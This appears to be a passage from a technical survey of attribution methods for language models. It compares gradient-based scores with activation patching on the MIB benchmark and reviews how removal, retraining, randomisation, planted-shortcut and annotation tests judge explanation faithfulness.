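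The interventions also have to be at the same token positions as the probes. The probes read the features at the last token, and the scores for effect size agreed better with interventions at that token than with interventions at every token.

In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed made small changes to sentences and checked whether the scores could identify the features whose activation had changed. The scores did well when the change added a clause that expressed sentiment, with an AUROC of 0.792, where guessing gives 0.5. They did little better than guessing, at 0.520, when the change deleted the only sentiment word. This may be because the scores usually grow with a feature's distance from its baseline, and a feature that has just disappeared is usually close to its baseline.

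### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

Researchers have compared gradients and interventions most thoroughly on internal components, such as attention heads. The standard intervention is activation patching, which needs two prompts. The original might be "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The counterfactual prompt swaps the names, so the answer is "John". You record the output $\tilde a_i$ of component $i$ on the counterfactual prompt, then run the original prompt again with $\tilde a_i$ in place of the component's normal output $a_i$. The component's effect is the resulting change in the difference between the two names' logits.

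Patching each component takes a separate forward pass. The method can also patch a single connection between two components, called an edge. According to Edin and colleagues, large models have billions of edges, so patching each one is impractical.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. If $z$ is now the difference between the two logits, replacing $a_i$ with $\tilde a_i$ changes it by approximately

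$$(\tilde a_i - a_i) \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial a_i}.$$

Attribution patching takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. For an edge from component $i$ to component $j$, it uses the gradient at the input of $j$. Arora and colleagues point out that attribution patching is input × gradient under a new name. The word-swap formula is the special case in which the component is a token's embedding.

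Attribution patching has the same weaknesses as the gradient it relies on. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one position, its softmax is almost flat, so the gradient predicts little change even if the patch would move the attention elsewhere. The estimate can also miss a component whose effects cancel. Suppose the slopes predict that patching a head will raise $z$ by 2 directly and lower it by 2 through a later head, giving an estimate of zero. If the later head responds less to large changes than its slope predicts and lowers $z$ by only 1, the true effect is 1. A moderate error on one route has then made the estimate miss the component entirely. Kramár and colleagues proposed a corrected version of attribution patching, AtP*, in 2024.

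### The component benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests whether a method can find the components that a model needs for a task. It uses four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, and tasks such as completing the sentence about Mary and John, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each method ranks the components, either the nodes (attention heads, the blocks between attention layers and the input) or the edges. The benchmark keeps the top $k$ and patches all the others at once with their counterfactual values. If $D(k)$ is the average logit difference that remains between the original and counterfactual answers, and $n$ is the number of components, the score at that size is

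$$\mathrm{Faith}(k) = \frac{D(k) - D(0)}{D(n) - D(0)}.$$

For example, if the logit difference is 4 in the intact model, −4 with everything patched and 2 with only the top tenth of components kept, the score is $6/8 = 0.75$. The main measure, CPR, is the area under the curve of this score against the share of components kept, from 0.1 to 100 percent. A random ranking gets about 0.25, because the score still rises to 1 when nothing is patched. CPR can exceed 1, since patching components that work against the original answer can make the logit difference larger than in the intact model.

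Edin and colleagues ranked edges with GIM, their method for estimating joint effects using a modified backward pass. The table compares GIM with other methods, including edge-by-edge activation patching, which has results for only three combinations of model and task. "Names" is the task with Mary and John.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Average over all tasks |
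|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Activation patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | – |
| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 1.56 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 | 2.13 |

Plain attribution patching is a poor substitute for the real intervention in the two names columns, and for Qwen2.5 it does no better than a random ranking. But GIM and integrated gradients both beat activation patching on Qwen2.5, even though activation patching measures every edge's effect exactly. On the benchmark's other measure, CMD, which ranks edges by the absolute size of their scores, GIM performed only about as well as integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may lead on CPR because it gets the signs right.

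Arora and colleagues ran a wider comparison on nodes, across 12 combinations of model and task. Their method, Matryoshka Attribution, averaged 2.06. The other averages below are 2.06 minus the gaps they report.

| Method | Average CPR on nodes |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.27 |
| Activation patching, restoring one node | 0.28 |
| Input × gradient | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 |
| Activation patching, replacing one node | 1.14 |
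| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.29 |
| GIM | 1.31 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 |

GIM's lead over integrated gradients almost disappears here if integrated gradients takes enough steps. Integrated gradients scored 0.25 with five steps, no better than chance, and 1.37 with ten steps on a separate set of validation examples for the names task with Qwen2.5. Thirty steps brought no further improvement on average. GIM and AttnLRP are nearly equal, as they were in the removal tests on words.

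The corrections in AtP* made little difference. In the eight combinations where Arora and colleagues ran both AtP* and the uncorrected version, the two CPR scores differed by at most 0.03. The corrections may still improve estimates for individual heads, because CPR measures only how well the whole ranking works.

The scores from the weaker gradient methods differed from those of Matryoshka Attribution mainly on MLP blocks, which sit between attention layers, and much less on attention heads. This is some evidence that saturation in the attention softmax didn't cause most of the errors. It isn't conclusive, because the gradient at an MLP block may have passed backwards through many later attention layers.

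### How an estimate can beat a measurement

Replacing one node at a time gives the exact effect of each replacement, but the benchmark replaces many nodes together. A ranking by single effects can therefore be correct for its own question and still do badly. Suppose the logit difference is

$$\min(a + b,\ 1) + 0.3c,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1 if components A, B and C keep their original values and 0 if they are patched. A and B do the same job, so patching either has no effect, while patching C lowers the total from 1.3 to 1. Single patching ranks C first. Keeping only C preserves 0.3 out of 1.3, or 23 percent. Integrated gradients gives A and B 0.5 each and C 0.3, and keeping only A preserves 77 percent.

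With room for two components, the result reverses. Single patching keeps C and one of the other two, which preserves everything. Integrated gradients keeps A and B, which still preserves only 77 percent. The best order is A, C, B, but a method that gives identical components identical scores cannot place C between A and B. So scores that estimate shares have an advantage when components back each other up, but choosing by them can also waste places on duplicates.

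The table includes two versions of activation patching. Replacing one node in the original run measures its leave-one-out effect, while restoring one node in the counterfactual run measures its effect alone. The second version did no better than chance, which suggests that most nodes in these tasks depend on one another and can seldom produce the answer alone. Leave-one-out effects detect that kind of dependence well.

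Redundancy is probably a serious problem only in some cases. On the validation examples, integrated gradients with ten steps beat single replacement in seven of the 12 combinations. Its lead in the average came entirely from the names task on two models, where it scored 1.59 on Gemma-2 and 1.52 on Llama-3.1, compared with 0.76 and 0.42 for single replacement. Averaged over the other ten combinations, single replacement was slightly ahead. Neither study checked whether the nodes that single replacement misjudged had duplicates, so redundancy is only a plausible explanation for the gap.

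Single replacement also took far more computation. It needed 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes per task, while integrated gradients with ten steps needed 1,000 to 10,000 backward passes.

Matryoshka Attribution does better by learning from joint interventions. At each training step, it picks a random number of nodes to keep, partly patches the rest according to the current scores, and uses the gradient to adjust the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Its gradients come from states like those in the test, with many nodes already patched. Its average on the validation examples fell from 2.06 to 1.33 with the learning switched off, close to the 1.30 of integrated gradients, so the extra performance comes from repeatedly updating the ranking and remeasuring the gradient.

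It also comes partly from a close match with the test. The method trains on logit differences at all sizes of $k$, which is nearly what CPR measures. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, its ranking of edges scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. A score that high means the partly patched model often gives the original answer a much larger logit advantage than the intact model does, so it does not closely reproduce the intact model's behavior.

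Arora and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that CPR gives little weight to small sets, since about four-fifths of the area comes from sets that keep at least 20 percent of the components. They therefore added a measure, compactness, which counts how often the model still prefers the original answer and gives small sets more weight. Matryoshka Attribution and integrated gradients with ten steps both averaged 0.47 on compactness for nodes, although the first was scored on test examples and the second on validation examples. Their large difference on CPR does not mean that integrated gradients is bad at finding the few components that matter most.

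### From components to words

In these studies, gradient scores matched the effects of interventions best when the change was small, the score and the intervention concerned the same output and positions, and some items had much larger effects than others. For larger changes, averaging gradients taken between the original and changed states was usually much better than using only the gradient at the original state. Agreement was poor among items with small effects, and it can also be poor when inputs or components duplicate one another.

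You and colleagues showed in BERT experiments on longer reviews that the finding about joint interventions holds for words too. Integrated gradients also needs enough steps when the inputs are words.

The benchmark scores for nodes do not carry over to words. GIM and integrated gradients perform equally well on nodes, but GIM was well ahead on words for most of the models that Edin and colleagues tested. The benchmark also produces one ranking for a whole task, averaged over many pairs of prompts, so errors on individual prompts can cancel, which cannot happen when explaining a single prediction.

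Depth probably also makes the effects of changing words harder to predict from gradients than the effects of changing components. A change to a word's embedding passes through every layer of the model before it reaches the output, while a change to a head near the end passes through only a few. Each extra layer can add to the gap between the actual output and the gradient's linear prediction. A first-order estimate that works for late heads may therefore fail for word swaps, which none of these studies measured directly.

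You can measure how well gradient estimates match actual effects on your own prompt with little compute. For "The capital of France is", you could estimate the effect of every possible replacement from one gradient, then run the model on 50 of them. Testing only the replacements with the most extreme estimates would exaggerate the agreement, as it probably did in the study of hints, so the 50 should also include some with middling and low estimates.

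## Whether tests of faithfulness can be trusted

You can check a method's scores on one prompt by running the model on changed versions of that prompt. But most people choose a method using published rankings, which come from a few standard tests. A method can pass any of these tests without identifying what the model depends on, and a method that does identify it can fail some of them.

### What removal tests reward

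*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) examines six tests that remove words and measure how the prediction changes. One checks whether removing the highest-scored word changes the predicted class. Another correlates each word's score with the effect of removing that word alone. No method can beat leave-one-out on either test, because leave-one-out scores each word by the effect of removing it, which is what both tests measure.

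Comprehensiveness and sufficiency involve removing several words, so leave-one-out no longer automatically gets the best score. But you can still search directly for the ranking that scores best. Zhou and Shah did this with beam search, which builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps only the most promising partial rankings at each step. They tested it with a RoBERTa classifier on film-review sentences averaging 19 words.

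| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient norm | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

LIME and SHAP come closest to the search, probably because they also learn from inputs with several words missing. If you accept these two measures as the definition of a good explanation, there is little reason besides computation to use anything but the search. Zhou and Shah considered the objection that the search might exploit quirks of its target measures, but found that it also did well on average on the other removal measures and was competitive in tests with known answers.

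Zhou and Shah also point out that every method scores best on some test, since you can always define a test as closeness to that method's own scores. A removal test can therefore show which method best predicts the effect of removing inputs, but not that this effect is the right thing to predict. Zhou and Shah would rather judge explanations by their practical usefulness. But highlights can help people without reflecting how the model works, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation shows.

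The conclusions from a test also depend on which methods it compares. When Edin and colleagues compared GIM with other methods, they left out perturbation methods because these take a lot of computation. Their results therefore rank only gradient methods.

### Comparing scores between models

Removal scores for different models are not on the same scale. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two linear models that have four inputs, all set to 1. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The weights are the correct attribution scores, yet ranking the inputs by them gives a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, which relies mostly on one input. Even if the second model's 0.2 input is wrongly ranked ahead of its 0.7 input, the score is 0.775, which is still higher than the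 first model's score with a correct ranking.

The same thing happens with trained networks. On short Yelp reviews, Edin and Motzfeldt's team tried every possible order of removal to find the highest score any method could get. This maximum was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first model and poor for the second. They found eleven published studies that compared such scores between models.

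Their solution is to rescale each score by the lowest and highest values possible for that model and input:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

Trying every order is impossible for long texts, so the limits were estimated with beam search, which took about ten minutes for a 512-token text with BERT. Rescaling often changed which models seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but it had much less effect on the ranking of the methods within a model. Across five datasets, the rank correlation between the original and rescaled results was 0.81 to 0.99 for methods, but 0.25 to 1.00 for models.

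In the earlier removal test, GIM scored 0.42 for comprehensiveness on Gemma-2 9B and 0.73 on LLaMA-3.2 3B. You can compare each score with other methods' scores on the same model, but the lower score on Gemma doesn't show that GIM explains Gemma less faithfully than LLaMA.

### What replaces the removed tokens, and how many

The replacement also matters, as the earlier results for Gemma-3 1B suggested. The table gives the best Jacobian Scope's lead over random removal on LAMBADA for each of the six models Liu and colleagues tested.

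| Model | Lead with zeros | Lead with padding |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.06 | 1.28 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.51 | 1.83 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.26 | 1.70 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 1.25 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.52 | 0.29 |

The gradient scores look about as good on Gemma as on the other models when the test uses zeros. When it uses padding, they look good on LLaMA and Qwen but only a little better than random on Gemma. The scores are the same in both tests, so a reader who saw only one set of results could draw the wrong conclusion about Gemma.

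Liu and colleagues avoided replacing tokens with end-of-sequence markers because these can become attention sinks. But Qwen uses the same token for padding and for the end of a sequence, so the padding results for Qwen may have this problem too. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences of the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, and reports that its method won all 40 comparisons on two models with eight billion parameters. All 40 used the same replacement, so they don't show whether the method would also win with a different one.

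*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) instead hides tokens through the attention mask, which avoids introducing an artificial vector. It removes up to 20 percent of the tokens, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest score up, and reports the difference between the two results. Random rankings should score about zero on this measure. Taking the difference cancels damage that is equal in both orders, but not the extra damage from removing high-scoring words that hold the sentence together.

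Two methods can also look similar or very different depending on the share of tokens removed. Suppose a text has 100 words, two of which each contribute 0.5 to the output. One method ranks them first and second, and another ranks them fifth and sixth. If you remove all the words one by one and average the total drop in output after each removal, the methods score 0.995 and 0.955. If you stop after five words, they score 0.9 and 0.1. Averaging over many removals dilutes the difference between methods, which Edin and Motzfeldt's team suggest is why rescaling had less effect on long texts.

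Some newer tests remove an amount of input that depends on the scores, rather than a fixed number of tokens. Soft-NC, on which *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* reported its largest lead, blanks out more of a token's embedding the higher the token's score. Two methods can therefore rank the tokens identically but cause different amounts to be removed. With three tokens, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would blank out most of the input, while scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would leave most of it intact. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that this can make such measures unfair, and adjusts them for the amount of information each method is expected to remove. Differences in the amount removed could explain part of HETA's lead on Soft-NC.

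### Do good removal scores vindicate gradients?

Liu and colleagues draw the strong conclusion that local sensitivity is a reliable proxy for causal relevance. Their evidence is that their scores, which use only local derivatives, do well in tests that blank out tokens.

The results show that the most sensitive tokens, as a group, usually include some whose loss matters. To call sensitivity reliable, you would also need to know how many important tokens it misses. The test can't measure this because it compares the scores with random removal and other gradient methods, not with the best possible ranking. Zhou and Shah's results allow a rough comparison with that ranking. On comprehensiveness, the gradient norm covered only 21 percent of the distance between the random scores and those found by search, and on sufficiency it covered 54 percent. Both figures are far too low to call the gradient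 norm reliable, though they come from one small classifier and short sentences and may not apply to larger models.

The good scores may also come from finding tokens that matter to almost any prediction. The Fisher and Temperature Scopes did well without using the correct word, which suggests that they find such tokens. An attention sink at the start of the prompt could be one. If zeroing its embedding disrupts the whole model, a method that gives the first token a high score will do well on every prompt. Removing a random 5 percent of the tokens would usually miss it. A baseline that always removes the first token and the last few would show how much of the lead comes from position alone, but Liu and colleagues didn't include one.

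### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a way to avoid testing a model on inputs unlike its training data. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), removes the pixels that a method scores highest from all the training and test images, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy falls. Several popular gradient methods did no better than random rankings.

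Retraining gives the model practice on inputs with blanks, but the test then measures the accuracy of a different model. Suppose two words in a review both reveal its sentiment and the original model uses only the first. A correct method scores the first word highest. After that word is removed, the retrained model learns to use the second, so accuracy stays the same and the correct method fails the test. A bad method can pass if the test instead keeps the highest-scored words and removes the rest. If the method happens to highlight different positions in positive and negative reviews, the retrained model can infer the label from the positions of the gaps, which keeps accuracy high even when useful words are gone. In a test that removes the highest-scored words, that high accuracy would count against the method.

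ROAR measures whether the removed inputs contained information that no other input could replace, which is useful for studying a dataset. Using it on a large language model would take a lot of compute, since each method needs a separate training run for each share of tokens removed. HETA's paper says that its ranking of methods stayed the same under retraining-based tests, but omits the results "for brevity".

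### When tests disagree

Two tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders even when neither test has technical faults. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for each pair among comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity uses an explanation's scores to predict how much the output will change under various perturbations, and averages the squared errors.

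One of the functions in *Normalized AOPC* shows how comprehensiveness and sufficiency can conflict. It adds 0.7 to the output if at least one of inputs A and B is present, and 0.3 if at least one of C and D is present. The table compares two rankings of the inputs. Sufficiency here is the average fall in the output when you remove the lowest-ranked inputs first.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
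|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| A, C, B, D | 0.425 | 0.325 |

The first ranking scores higher on comprehensiveness because removing A and B together lowers the output by 0.7. The second scores higher on sufficiency because keeping A and C preserves the whole output. So a ranking does better on comprehensiveness if it lists duplicates together, but better on sufficiency if it leaves the redundant copies until last.

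Infidelity can disagree with both because it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Suppose removing one word lowers the output by 6 and removing another lowers it by 4. Scores of 3 and 2 put the words in the right order but have a mean squared error of 6.5, while scores of 4 and 5 put them in the wrong order but have an error of only 2.5. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies four tests to six models and cautions that the size of this error depends on the scale of the output and the strength of the perturbation. Its comparison uses only seven prompts, so small differences between methods could easily be due to chance.

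Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because "faithful" doesn't fully specify what an explanation claims. Highlighting a phrase could mean that the prediction needs it or that it is enough for the prediction. They rewrite eight tests in terms of three choices: which changed inputs to run, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that no combination of these choices is correct for every purpose, so researchers have to justify theirs by how people will use the explanation.

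They apply this to credit decisions, because US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons. Suppose low income and high debt would each have been enough for a rejection. An explanation that names only income does well on sufficiency, but an applicant who raises their income will be rejected again. Comprehensiveness is better here because it favours naming both. Choosing a test to fit the explanation's purpose is more helpful than arguing about which test measures true faithfulness, but it also lets a developer pick the purpose that suits their method. Stating the purpose before running the tests would reduce that risk.

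### Scrambled weights

A randomisation test checks whether an explanation depends on the model at all. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced an image network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the explanations before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. Some methods produced nearly the same explanations for trained and randomised networks, which suggested that those explanations showed the edges in the image rather than what the network had learned.

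Passing the randomization test is weak evidence that a method is faithful, since a method that gave each network its own random scores would pass easily. Alexander Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that uninformative explanations can also do very well on the test.

They also showed that a good method can fail the test. When only the upper layers have random weights, the lower layers still produce the same strong and weak signals, and the strong signals still tend to affect the output most, so a correct explanation should change only partly. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the original failures came from the image tasks rather than the methods. For example, if the object that determines the label is the only thing in the picture, the correct explanations for many different networks will be similar.

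Language models have a similar complication because part of the influence of a token's position comes from the architecture, and scrambling the weights does not remove it. So if the scores for a trained model and a scrambled one favour the same positions, both sets of scores may be right.

### Planted shortcuts

The tests described so far have no correct answer to compare the scores with. In 2022, Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues created one by adding artificial tokens that determined the label to part of a text dataset. They trained BERT and an older type of network on the data, confirmed that the models had learned the shortcut, and checked whether each method ranked the shortcut tokens highest. Some popular versions of standard methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method others had dismissed as too simple did remarkably well on BERT.

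It is essential to check that the model uses the shortcut. If ordinary words also reveal the label, the model may not rely on the planted token, and a method that gives the token a low score could be right. A method could also find the token for the wrong reason, such as an unusually large embedding. Scoring the same texts with a model trained without the shortcut would expose this problem, because a sound method should no longer rank the token first.

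A method that finds a planted shortcut may still fail on normal text. A single token that decides the answer is about the easiest case, whereas an ordinary prediction may depend on many weak clues or on facts that the prompt repeats. For generative models, the closest equivalent to the planted-shortcut test is the prompt-injection test that ContextCite passed. It is slightly weaker because the instruction's effect comes from the model's general tendency to follow instructions, not from a rule that researchers trained into it.

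Another test uses a model with misleading gradients, such as Wang and colleagues' merged classifiers, whose gradients pointed to words that hardly mattered to the predictions. These classifiers test whether a method can avoid reporting influence that isn't there. A good method should pass this test and also find planted shortcuts, which shows that it can detect influence.

### Human annotations and agreement between methods

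Many studies compare attribution scores with the words that people marked as important. This measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the annotators mark the words they would use to solve the task, without knowing how the model solves it. For example, if a classifier relies only on a planted, meaningless token, a correct explanation highlights that token and matches none of the human marks, while an explanation that highlights the words people marked agrees with them fully but fails to reveal the shortcut.

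An explanation's agreement with people is informative only if you already know that the model solves the task as they do. Otherwise, low agreement could mean that either the explanation or the model is wrong.

*DMDIntel* (2026) shows how this can affect the reading of a removal test. It replaced the highest-scored tokens with spaces, and accuracy on HateXplain, a dataset of hateful posts, fell sharply when the scores came from integrated gradients. But integrated gradients also had low recall, meaning that it found fewer of the tokens in a reference set, and the paper concludes that the method misses tokens that are essential in context. If the reference set reflects human judgement, the classifier may instead have needed only a few slurs, and integrated gradients may have correctly identified them.

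Comparing methods with one another doesn't require annotations. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues studied what they called the disagreement problem by measuring how often methods chose the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. They found frequent disagreement. The data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to resolve it and often relied on personal preference.

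Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because each can correctly measure a different quantity, as happened with the two redundant inputs in $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$. But agreement is only weak evidence that methods are right. Someone who used only gradients and leave-one-out on that function would conclude that neither input matters, because both methods give each input a score of zero. The methods that Xie and Al-Moubayed compared on GPT-2 agreed fairly well, but all of them predicted the effects of interventions poorly.

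### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes a definition of faithfulness with two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effects of a named family of interventions within a stated tolerance. If $\Delta z$ is the measured change in a logit and $\widehat{\Delta z}$ is the change that the scores predict, then

$$|\Delta z - \widehat{\Delta z}| \le \xi$$

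for each intervention in the family. The second condition, validity, requires that developers trained the model on inputs changed in this way, or explicitly prepared it for them.

This is a clear improvement on asking whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Anyone who claims faithfulness has to say which changes they mean and how much error they allow, so others can check the claim. The two conditions also separate two common problems. Gradients can fail the agreement condition because they predict large changes badly, while blanking tests on ordinary models fail the validity condition.

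The tolerance $\xi$ should be small compared with the interventions' effects on the logit. If no intervention in the family changes the logit by more than 0.5, a method that assigns zero to every token satisfies agreement with $\xi = 0.5$. The definition also uses a single logit, which can change without affecting the probabilities, so a difference between two logits would be safer.

The paper comes from Guide Labs, whose team includes Adebayo, and it presents the company's own model, Steerling-8B, as the solution. Masking satisfies the validity condition for Steerling-8B because the model was trained to fill in masked tokens. Agreement is also exact by design for human-readable concepts, since the model computes each logit by summing the concepts' contributions and a remainder.

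The case is weaker for input tokens. The paper defines a token's score as the change measured when that token is masked, so the score matches the effect of that one change by definition. It doesn't necessarily predict the effect of masking two tokens together. In the earlier example of the email and the calendar note, removing either document had almost no effect, but removing both had a large one. Training on masked text makes both single-token and two-token measurements meaningful, but it doesn't make the two-token effect predictable from the single-token scores.

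The paper argues that explanations of ordinary models can't guarantee either condition, because nobody trained the models to support them. That is fair for blank embeddings, but too pessimistic for changes that produce normal text. A model trained on ordinary sentences has seen many like "The capital of Italy is", so replacing "France" with "Italy" already meets the validity condition. You can then test agreement by running the model on the new sentence and comparing the actual change in output with the predicted one.
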